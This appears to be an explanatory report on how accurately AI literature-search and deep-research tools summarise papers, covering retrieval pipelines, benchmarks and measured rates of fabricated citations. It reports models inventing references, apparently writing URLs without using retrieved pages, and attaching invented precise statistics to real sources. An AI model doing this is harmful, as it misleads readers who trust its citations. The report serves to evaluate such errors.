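# AI tools for summarising and synthesising research: how accurate they are and whether they keep people informed

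## What are these tools, and what would it take for them to keep someone informed?

AI tools for research synthesis find scientific papers, summarise them, and combine their findings into a single account. Nearly all the current ones run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents and write prose on request. A model's output is equally fluent whether or not it is true, so most of these tools first fetch documents for the model to read, a step called retrieval.

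People want such tools mainly because nobody can read all the research that bears on their work. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers on arXiv, an open repository, usually before any journal has reviewed them. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), a post on arXiv's blog. The AI category has grown faster than the rest, about sixfold in two years by the count in Torres's *No. 028* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on how AI affects scientific practice.

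Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *TLDR*, compiled a collection of computer science papers whose abstracts average 159 words. At that length, October's abstracts come to about 6.7 million words, which would take nearly 450 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A full-time working month has about 170 hours. Someone who follows only a tenth of arXiv would still spend about 45 hours a month reading abstracts.

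AI is also part of the reason for the flood. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two papers a calendar month, because AI tools have made papers much quicker to produce. October still set a record, though it is a day longer than September and the daily rate barely changed. Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, relays arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", authors who slice one study into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. The raw count therefore overstates how much there is to learn, and keeping up now involves more deciding what to ignore. Review articles used to help with that, but Gault adds that in late 2025 arXiv stopped routinely accepting them in computer science because language models were producing so many poor ones.

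### Four kinds of tool

Literature search assistants such as Undermind find papers but leave most of the reading to the user. The user describes a topic in ordinary sentences, and the program searches an index of academic papers in several rounds, follows citations from one paper to another and ranks the results by a language model's judgement of their relevance. In an August 2025 post, *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Tay argues that this slow, repeated searching is the real advance in the whole family of tools, and imagines a version of Google Scholar that searches this way but writes no prose. Undermind also helps to orient the user by listing foundational work, meaning the papers that the relevant papers cite most, and adjacent work, meaning papers that cite those foundations but fall outside the topic.

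A deep research agent plans and runs many searches by itself, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. The best-known example is the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says a report takes 5 to 30 minutes and can draw on hundreds of online sources. In the same piece, OpenAI warns that the agent sometimes invents facts, may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often fails to convey how uncertain a finding is. The product's name has covered several systems. It launched on a version of OpenAI's o3 model, a cheaper variant on o4-mini joined it in April 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI moved it to a model based on GPT-5.2. An error rate for "deep research" is therefore of little use without a date and a model version.

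Tay separates general agents of this sort, which browse the open web, from academic ones, which mostly search an index of papers. He would not use the general ones for academic work.

Systematic review software is for reviews that follow a protocol, which the reviewers fix in advance, to find, select and combine all the studies on a question. The process is strict because other people must be able to see how the reviewers arrived at their set of studies. Much of the labour goes into screening, which means deciding whether each search result belongs in the review. Elicit, a research assistant that also does ordinary searches, has a separate workflow for systematic reviews. Several search assistants and academic agents now show how many searches they ran and what each one added. Tay welcomes this but points out that a specialist in systematic reviews might not be impressed by how much they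 disclose.

Paper summarisers and explainers start from a paper that somebody has already found. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific literature, shows a machine-written sentence under many of its search results, labelled TLDR ("too long; didn't read"). An explainer describes research for readers outside its specialism and can run to several pages. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of one-sentence summaries written by large language models, mentions related work on "lay summarization", which aims to make science accessible to the general public.

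The four increasingly overlap. Elicit is the obvious example, since it searches, writes reports and supports screening. Torres notes that since 30 September 2026 it can also monitor a literature daily or weekly and send an updated summary each time, so the researcher need not repeat the search by hand.

### From one sentence to a whole report

Early work on automatic summarising dealt mostly with news stories. The Allen Institute for AI opened Semantic Scholar in 2015, and five years later Cachola and colleagues at the institute trained models to summarise a computer science paper in a single sentence. Papers in their collection averaged about 5,000 words and the summaries 21, a much greater reduction than in any other collection they compared. The models learned from 1,992 papers, each with one summary by its own authors. The team kept another 3,419 summaries for tuning and testing, some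 by authors and some by students who condensed peer reviewers' comments. In November 2020 Semantic Scholar added the feature to its results pages for nearly 10 million computer science papers, as the library news site infoDOCKET (2020) reported. Companies such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind then searched Semantic Scholar's freely available records and those of similar open databases. Google released Deep Research to paying users of its Gemini assistant on 11 December 2024. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, described it as a way to explore complex topics and get the findings in a readable report. OpenAI's agent followed on 2 February 2025, and by August of that year Tay was comparing a range of academic agents.

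### Three errors

A fabricated citation, which Tay calls a ghost reference, is a reference to a work or web page that does not exist. Passing one on is embarrassing, but a reader can catch it in a minute by looking up the title.

A misattributed claim is harder to catch. The source exists but does not support the claim, so the reader has to open it and search for a passage that may not be there. Tay gives the example of a sentence saying the Earth is flat, followed by a citation to himself. If his document contains that statement, the citation is faithful to its source even though the sentence is false. Conversely, a true sentence can cite a paper on some other subject. A report can therefore do well on a citation check and badly on a fact check, or the reverse.

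Omission means leaving out a study, finding or condition that the reader needed. The gap isn't visible in the report, so a reader who checks every citation and finds each one sound still won't know that an important trial is missing. Whether a gap counts as an error also depends on the reader's purpose, because a 21-word summary of a 5,000-word paper has to drop almost everything.

Cachola and colleagues categorised the contents of human-written summaries for a sample of 76 papers. Of the summaries written by the papers' authors, 86% named the field of study and 29% gave a result. Of those based on peer reviews, 91% named the field and 17% gave a result. The models were trained on a separate set of author-written summaries. If that set was similar, a model that imitated it perfectly would usually leave out what the study found.

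Their worked example shows a subtler loss. The paper proposes a way to measure the complexity of a neural network, and the one-line summary states that the measure captures the network's salient properties. In the paper's conclusion, that idea rests on a particular experiment, which tried to get a signal for when to stop training, but the signal never triggered. The summary omits this evidence, so the reader cannot tell how strong it was.

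### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search did. Recall is the share of all relevant works that the search finds (medical reviewers call it sensitivity). Precision is the share of the works it returns that are relevant.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 papers, of which 40 are relevant to a question. A search returns 50 papers, and 30 of those are relevant. Its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The user has to discard 20 irrelevant papers and is missing 10 relevant ones without knowing it.

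It is easy to raise either number if you let the other fall. Returning all 10,000 papers would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.4%, while returning a single relevant paper would give perfect precision but a recall of 2.5%. People who write systematic reviews generally accept low precision to get high recall, because a missing study can change the conclusion, while an irrelevant one only takes time to discard. Someone who wants three good papers to read would rather have high precision.

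The user can work out precision by checking the 50 results, but she can't work out recall because she doesn't know there were 40 to find. To measure recall, evaluators need an independent list of what the search should have found, and the accuracy of the recall figure depends on the quality of that list.

### Four tests of being informed

A civil servant who has a week to advise a minister on a new line of research might ask one of these tools for a report. Whether the report leaves her informed depends on whether it covers what matters, whether it is correct and up to date, and whether she understands it well enough to act.

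Coverage is related to recall, but it also depends on what the missed papers contain. The ten papers that the imaginary search missed might all repeat what the other thirty found, in which case she has lost nothing. Or one of them might be the large trial that overturned the others' findings. Because so many papers add little, a tool's recall could rise for months without its users learning anything new.

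Correctness takes in fabricated citations and misattributed claims, and also the plain false statement that a real source really does make.

Information can be correct but out of date. For example, a report that put arXiv's intake at about 20,500 papers a month would be accurate and well sourced for September 2024, but wrong by half for autumn 2026. Scheduled monitoring, which Elicit now offers, addresses this problem directly. It does less for coverage, because a search that misses part of a field will miss it every time it runs, and regular new summaries may make the gap harder to suspect.

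The last test is about the reader, so nobody can settle it by inspecting the report. A ten-page account could be complete, accurate and current and still leave the civil servant unable to say which finding would change her advice. A correct one-line summary might leave her worse off if she thought it was complete. How much she needs to understand depends on her task. Choosing which papers to read requires much less understanding than recommending a rule.

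Tay thinks a researcher should use the tools to get an overview of an unfamiliar field and then read the papers, and should not copy out the tools' prose. He acknowledges that newcomers are the least able to spot mistakes, but argues that someone after the gist of an area can tolerate a few unsupported sentences, particularly if she was going to read the papers anyway. That seems right for a doctoral student with a month to spare. But the argument depends heavily on the reader going on to the papers, and the civil servant with a week may never open them. If she reads only the report, it has to meet a much higher standard of accuracy.

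## How does a tool turn a question into a cited report?

Most tools that write cited reports follow the same steps. A program rewrites the user's question into searches, runs them against an index of papers and ranks the results. It then passes the best passages to a language model, which drafts an answer, attaches citations and checks its own draft. Each step uses only the output of the one before, so a paper that the search misses can't appear in the report.

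Commercial vendors disclose little about their versions of this chain. OpenScholar is a better example because its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, released the model, the index and the test questions. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. The program can use different language models for the writing. Asai and colleagues trained a small one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and also ran the same steps with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

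### Rewriting the question

Suppose a librarian types "Can Google Scholar be used alone for systematic reviews?", an example from Tay's *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input* (2026). Many search engines handle a full question badly, so a language model first turns it into search terms, perhaps "Google Scholar" AND "systematic review", with some synonyms. Several academic tools show her this rewritten query, and she can correct it if it looks wrong.

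OpenScholar's model writes keywords for Semantic Scholar, whose search service handles long questions poorly. For each keyword, the program takes the ten most-cited papers. This is a reasonable way to find established work, but it is likely to miss new papers because they have no citations yet.

At this step, the model typically errs by dropping a condition from the question. If it drops "alone" from the librarian's question, the search will find papers that used Google Scholar alongside other databases, which answer a different question. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call this restriction neglect. In their example, an agent asked for full-time jobs ignores "full-time". The tool can then do every later step correctly and still produce a report on the wrong subject.

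### Keyword search and semantic search

Keyword search scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words. It is good at finding exact names and technical terms, but it fails when a paper uses different words from the query. In a search for "systematic reviews", a paper that only uses the term "evidence syntheses" will rank low or not appear.

Semantic search is designed to match meaning instead. A neural network converts each passage into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts about similar things. The program embeds the question the same way, multiplies each number in the question's list by the corresponding number in the passage's list, and adds up the results. A higher total means a closer match.

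If each text were represented by only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), passage A (0.8, 0.6) and passage B (1, 0). Passage A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and passage B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so A ranks first. The program can embed every passage in advance, which makes the search fast even over a huge collection.

OpenScholar's collection holds 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues split the text into about 234 million passages of 250 words, each labelled with its paper's title. For each question, the program fetches the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and adds results from a keyword search and from a web search limited to academic sites. The collection leaves out paywalled papers, and the version in the preprint stops at October 2024, so later papers can come only from the two live searches.

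Semantic search always returns its nearest matches, even if nothing in the collection answers the question. A passage can also match the question's topic but be useless as evidence, such as one about how Google Scholar counts citations.

There is also a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) analyses how long the lists of numbers must be for every possible set of k documents out of n to have a query that scores those k clearly above the rest. Each set needs its own query, and the clear gap in scores forces these queries some distance apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart can fit in the space. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the gap is 2γ and each list has d numbers, the number of possible sets can't exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d.

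For a gap of 0.2 and a collection of 10 million documents, an embedding needs at least 521 numbers per document to be able to return any chosen set of 100. Returning any chosen set of 1,000 takes at least 4,257, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest research embeddings. In a small experiment, Weller and colleagues found that the practical requirement was several times higher than these minimums.

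The limit matters less for ordinary questions. Nobody will ask for most of the possible sets, and OpenScholar doesn't need its 100 passages to be exactly the right ones, because it sorts them again afterwards. The limit does affect questions that join several unrelated conditions, which are routine in systematic reviews. Weller and colleagues also built a simple test, with queries such as "who likes apples?", that even leading embedding models failed.

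Many tools now run both keyword and semantic searches and merge the results, which Tay calls hybrid search. Each method finds some papers the other misses.

### Searching with an invented answer

A question often doesn't look much like the passage that answers it. The librarian's question is short, while the passage she needs is a paragraph of findings from a journal. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, proposed a way round this called HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings). A language model writes a paragraph that answers the question, and the program embeds that paragraph and looks for real passages close to it. The model can also write several paragraphs, and the program then averages their embeddings with that of the question.

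The invented paragraph may be false. For the Google Scholar question, Tay found that a search system, before it had retrieved any evidence, generated a passage saying that Google Scholar was not sufficient on its own. He argues that this isn't necessarily a problem. The program discards the invented text after the search, and an embedding doesn't preserve details precisely, so a paragraph with a wrong number still has an embedding close to those of real papers on the subject.

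Gao and colleagues tested HyDE on a standard set of web searches from 2019, using a score out of 100 that rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten. HyDE scored 61.3, keyword search 50.6 and plain embedding search 44.5. On a collection of Covid-19 research, HyDE had no advantage over keyword search, scoring 59.3 against 59.5. Keyword search also found more of the relevant papers in its first 100 results there, 49.8% against 41.4%.

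HyDE may owe part of its success to what the language model already learned in training. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, had seven models write hypothetical passages for claims in three fact-checking collections, then separated the claims whose passages contained the real evidence from the rest. On scientific claims, with GPT-4o-mini writing the passages, HyDE found 68.4% of the relevant evidence in its first five results for the first group and 50.8% for the second. Plain embedding search found 55.1% across both groups.

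That comparison isn't quite fair to HyDE, because the claims the model had no information about may be harder for any search, while the 55.1% covers easy and hard claims together. Still, it is a reason for caution with new or obscure findings, which can't have been in a model's training data. People who use a tool to follow recent research are looking for such findings.

### Ranking and reading

By this point OpenScholar has 100 to 1,000 passages, which have to be narrowed to about ten. A second, slower model called a reranker takes in the question and one passage together and scores how well the passage answers it. The embedding step can't do this because it processes every passage before anyone has asked a question. OpenScholar then allows at most three passages from any one paper and gives some extra weight to papers with many citations.

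Asai and colleagues measured how much the reranker contributes by removing it. They used a citation score out of 100 that reflects both whether each statement that needs a citation has one that supports it and whether each citation supports its statement. Without the reranker, the score fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for the small model and from 39.5 to 22.9 for GPT-4o, and no other part of the program made as much difference.

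A paper the reranker ranks eleventh has no influence on the answer. The experts who judged OpenScholar's answers complained that it sometimes cited outdated papers, or papers less relevant than the key work in the field.

Sending the model more passages can make its answers worse. Llama 3.1 8B, the off-the-shelf model from which Asai and colleagues made their small one, can accept roughly 90,000 words at a time, but its answers improved as the number of passages rose from five to ten and got worse after that. The version they trained on scientific questions maintained its performance with up to about 20 passages.

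The model also reads passages rather than whole papers. A 250-word passage might report that a search found 94% of the relevant studies, while the previous passage says which medical specialty this applied to. The model may then state the figure as if it held for all of medicine.

### Drafting, citing and checking

The language model now writes an answer from the passages and puts a number after each claim to show which passage it used. The numbers refer to a fixed list of real passages, which largely prevents fabricated citations. In the same experiments, GPT-4o working from memory made up most of its references. The model can still put the wrong number on a correct sentence, or merge two studies into a statement that neither supports.

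After drafting an answer, OpenScholar's model writes up to three comments on it, such as a note that the answer should cover more than one type of task. If a comment points to missing material, the model writes a new search query and the program fetches more passages. The model then revises the draft one comment at a time. Finally, it looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds one from the passages it has.

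This checking helped GPT-4o but did little for the small model. When Asai and colleagues removed the comments, GPT-4o's citation score dropped from 39.5 to 31.0, while the small model's rose from 47.9 to 50.2. Revision can also make a draft worse. While preparing training data, they had a model compare first drafts with final ones, and it rated the first draft better about 20% of the time because the later version was repetitive or over-edited.

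In the final pass, the model adds citations to finished sentences, so it has to judge whether each source fits a claim it wrote itself. If it misread a passage when writing the claim, it may well misread it again.

### How well OpenScholar did

Asai and colleagues also built a test called ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience and 208 long answers by experts. The 2,759 questions from biomedicine and neuroscience have no answer to compare with and test only whether a tool's citations support its claims. Another 100, in computer science, have a marking scheme that lists on average 4.4 points a good answer should make. Doctoral students and more senior researchers wrote full answers to the remaining 108, taking about 56 minutes per answer.

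OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness and PaperQA2, another literature tool, by 5.5%, according to *Nature*'s press release (Nature Asia, *Computer science*, 2026). The preprint's summary gives 5% and 7%, but its detailed results match the published figures. Those figures cover only the 100 computer science questions, on which the small version of OpenScholar scored 51.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) gave the marks, basing 60% of each on the experts' points and 40% on general qualities, including length.

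GPT-4o had no access to papers in that comparison. When Asai and colleagues gave it passages from OpenScholar's collection and had it write a single draft, it scored 52.4, slightly more than the small OpenScholar. With the full set of steps, it scored 57.7. So more than half of the improvement came from having papers to read.

The comparison with PaperQA2 is also rough, because Asai and colleagues had to rebuild its library without paywalled papers, which may have held it back. PaperQA2 still had a higher citation score than the small OpenScholar on three of the four sets of questions. OpenScholar cost about 0.3 cents a question, against 30 cents or more for PaperQA2.

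Sixteen experts compared OpenScholar's answers with human ones on the 108 questions that had full answers. Twelve of the experts had also written answers, but none judged a question they had answered themselves. The experts preferred the small version of OpenScholar 51% of the time and the human answer 37%, with the rest ties. They preferred OpenScholar 70% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its answers, but preferred GPT-4o without any papers only 32% of the time.

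OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the human ones, and people often prefer longer answers. To test whether length affected the results, Asai and colleagues took 50 questions and had GPT-4o shorten the answers it had produced with OpenScholar to about 333 words, close to the human average. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones, or called it a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers to all 108 questions.

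This is fairly good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the GPT-4o version's lead. The small version wasn't tested this way, and its lead was narrower. A condensed answer also keeps some of the long one's benefit, because it draws on everything the long one covered, and coverage was the reason the experts gave most often for their choices.

Accuracy is a bigger worry than length. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have focused more on writing quality than on whether the facts and citations were right. Their preference therefore shows that experts found the answers useful on a quick reading.

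GPT-4o is also an old baseline. The version in these tests dates from May 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so the margins are a poor guide to how OpenScholar would compare with a current assistant that can search. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar's approach led to the report writer in the institute's research assistant, Asta, and the team is now extending it to multi-step searches.

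### Agents that search in a loop

OpenScholar goes through its steps more or less once, with a few extra searches if its comments show they are needed. A deep research agent repeats the steps, choosing each new search based on what it has read so far. Given the Google Scholar question, an agent might read in its first round that Google Scholar shows no more than 1,000 results for any search. It could then look for studies of how many relevant papers fall outside that limit, a search the librarian's question would not have led to directly.

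PaperQA, the forerunner of PaperQA2, was an early version of this idea. As *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* explains, it can search for papers, gather evidence from them or write an answer, and it returns to searching and gathering if it needs more evidence.

Some tools also divide the work among several agents. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic's 2025 account of how the Research feature in its assistant Claude does this. One agent plans the research and creates others, which search different aspects of the question at the same time and send back condensed findings. A diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* also includes a separate agent for citations. A model can take in only so much text at once, so splitting the job lets the system cover far more material, though the report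 may not be more accurate.

When an agent searches in a loop, an early mistake can shape later searches. Zhan and colleagues examined this in six agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on 100 difficult questions. They picked 75 of these because two other agents had done badly on them and wrote the other 25 so that they had no answer, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower. In the five agents whose planning they could follow, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim. But when errors did spread in OpenAI's and Google's agents, more than 57% of the original mistakes came in the first third of the run.

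The agents also relied heavily on what they found first, using far fewer passages from later searches even when those were more relevant. Some of this may be sensible, since an agent needs less new material once it has settled a point. The agents were also more likely to use material that was repeated across the results. Among the most relevant quarter of the results, they left out 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. A finding that only one study reports will usually be in a small group, so a lone contrary trial is more likely to be left out than a point that dozens of papers repeat.

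In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 465 tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent programs, for a total of 2,790 runs. Experts marked each step where a mistaken or unsupported judgement affected the route to the answer. They found at least one such step in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the successful ones, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound research. The agents searched often and made relatively few errors doing so. Errors were much more frequent when the agents chose between candidate answers or wrote up their conclusions. The tasks were mostly puzzles with one short, checkable answer, so the proportions may differ for a literature report.

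### Which agent makes which mistake

When several agents pass notes to each other, a wrong citation in the final report could have come from any of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for tracing such errors to the agent that introduced them. The paper applies it to MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, three open-source systems that led a public ranking of deep research agents. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report.

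The method takes a sentence that one agent wrote and compares it only with the material that agent received. There are four possible errors:

- The material doesn't support the sentence, which Hirsch and colleagues call a hallucination.
- The material supports it, but only through a part that had no citation.
- The material had a citation and the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs and lost others.

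For each faulty sentence in the final report, the method first checks the work of the agent that wrote it. If that work was sound, the method checks whatever supplied the agent's material, and continues back until it finds an error.

Agents that condensed one document at a time did best, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. AI-Q's searcher also summarised all the results of a query together, and 62.0% of the sentences in those summaries had errors. The figure was 70.8% for AI-Q's researcher, whose notes combine several documents. Combining sources seems much harder for these systems than shortening them, though the choice of model also affects the comparison, since AI-Q uses a small model for its researcher.

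AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in only 30.9% of its sentences, yet it accounted for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the final errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The orchestrator's share is high partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also stops at the first error it finds when tracing back from the report. If the orchestrator dropped a citation from a sentence that the researcher had already got wrong, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator, so its true share may be lower.

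TrajectoryKit runs a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, and 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. It typically invented a precise statistic and cited a real source for it that doesn't contain it. This is probably the worst kind of error for a reader, because a precise number with a real link looks especially trustworthy. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than how the agents are arranged, but they didn't test this by swapping models within one system.

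They tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, each on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations. Each fix raised the share of claims with a supporting citation from about 65% to about 70%. Each figure is uncertain by around four points, so the gain may be partly due to chance. The share of citations that support their claims rose more clearly with the extracts, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

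The tracing depends on an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, which chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. That is accurate enough to find the weak part of a system, but not to trust the judge's label for any single sentence.

### How small losses add up

Findings can be lost or distorted at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose, using invented rates, that a tool retrieves 80% of the relevant findings, reads 90% of those correctly and writes up 90% of those correctly. About 65% of the relevant findings (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) would reach the reader intact.

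Out of 100 relevant findings, the tool misses 20, misreads 8 and misstates about 7 when writing the report. A reader who opened every cited source could catch most of those 15 errors but none of the 20 omissions.

An agent that searches repeatedly might retrieve 90% of the findings instead of 80%. But if it also passes them through one more agent, and that agent and the two other steps each keep 90% of what they receive, about 66% of the findings reach the report (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is barely more than the 65% that would arrive without the repeated searching and the extra agent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

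## How often do the tools cite sources that do not exist?

The rate at which AI tools invent references differs from the share of invented references in published papers, although people often quote one as if it were the other. Researchers can remove invented references before they publish, and those that reach a journal can't always be traced to a particular tool. In a 2026 test, language models citing from memory made up more than half of their references, whereas the fabricated share of references in arXiv papers is probably below 1%.

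### Citing from memory

A language model without retrieval cannot look papers up. It has learned from its training text what references look like (a few surnames, a year, a title full of the topic's usual terms, a journal in the right field), and it writes whatever words are likely to come next. Those words may well form the correct reference if thousands of papers cite the work, but for an obscure work they are more likely to form a plausible mix of details. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, mention an experiment on mental health research that fits this explanation. About 6% of the references on major depression were fabricated, against 28% to 29% of those on less-studied disorders such as binge eating.

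Training can make the problem worse. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers also adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, which tends to reward a confident reply over "I don't know". The paper cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still invent references when they cannot search the web. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it in full, without web access. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of the four indexes they searched. By this measure, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses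 were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest fabrication rate, 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Declining is sensible for a model that can't look anything up, but only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in more than 3% of its responses.

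The models often got details wrong even when they cited real papers. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, but the title, identifier, journal, year and authors were all correct in only 48.1%. The most common error across the models was to give the correct first author and invent the others.

This test is harsher than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that Topaz's team had found in print, so there may not always have been a real paper that fitted. The prompt also required a complete reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a study of ten commercial models, found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for references. It also found that 95.6% of the citations that at least three models agreed on were accurate, compared with 16.5% of all citations.

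### Web addresses from tools that search

Retrieval should prevent most invented citations, because the tool has real pages to cite, but it didn't prevent all of them in the commercial assistants of 2024 and 2025. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) used answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, which other researchers had collected from two deep research agents and eight assistants with web search.

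A program extracted each web address from the answers and tried to open it. An address that failed to open counted as dead, unless the site had refused access to an automated visitor, as academic publishers often do. The program then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed but gone offline. If it had none, Rao and colleagues counted the address as fabricated.

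The fabricated share ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses checked | Dead, for any reason | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

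Google's agent cited about 113 links per question, so its typical report contained about 15 fabricated ones. OpenAI's agent cited about 41, of which one or two were fabricated.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate more than ordinary assistants with search, at rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the addresses behind the 10.7%, and OpenAI's agent fabricated less than the average assistant. The comparison included only these two agents, so the result reflects Google's agent in 2025 more than agents in general.

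None of the dead web addresses cited by GPT-4o search preview and three other OpenAI models had an archived copy. An assistant that copies addresses from search results should occasionally cite a page that has since gone offline. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that these models wrote some addresses without using what they had retrieved, though the researchers couldn't inspect the systems to check.

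The method can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page that ever existed, so some real pages count as fabricated. An invented address counts as real if it happens to open a page about something else. The sample is also smaller than the 53,090 addresses given in the paper's summary, since the ten systems account for 23,269.

Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same kind of check, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summary's description of this as a reduction to under 1% is a little generous, because 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were still classed as likely fabrications in the detailed results. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses,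 mostly because sites blocked it, but 89% of the 600 checked more closely led to working sites.

How well the correction works also depends on the model. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still dead.

### Why specialised tools rarely invent references

Tay argues that academic tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent a reference, because the language model doesn't write the references itself. As in OpenScholar, the model puts only a label for each source in its answer. Ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a paper the search returned, and replaces the label with the title, authors and link from the database. If the model makes up a label, the check fails and the model has to try again. Vendors don't fully disclose their designs,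 so Tay is partly inferring this from how the tools behave.

In 2026 Tay tested the argument on 100 references, 50 from Consensus's Deep Search and 50 from Undermind. A checking service matched 93 to real works and marked seven as suspicious. Tay looked up the seven by hand, and all were real papers with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or the title of an earlier version.

Finding no fabrications in a sample of 100 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is roughly the rate for the best systems in Rao's study. The design itself is stronger evidence, as are two 2024 studies cited by Tay that found essentially no fabricated references from Elicit and SciSpace. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found the same pattern in medicine, using questions about a children's operation.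 All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, were verifiable, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 were fabricated.

Tay's claim is compatible with Rao's results because the tools work differently. An academic tool's code can check each citation against a fixed, complete index. The open web has no such index, and a general agent's model may write the addresses itself. In principle, a general agent could also cite only pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that OpenAI's agent may already do something similar.

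The studies also counted different things. A reference to a real paper can still contain a fabricated web address or another wrong detail. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) covers 641 references that a human searcher hadn't found, produced by mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini. Of these, 3% were to papers that don't exist and another 64% had at least one wrong detail, so the error rate in this sample is 3% or 67%, depending on whether wrong details count.

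### Fabricated citations in published papers

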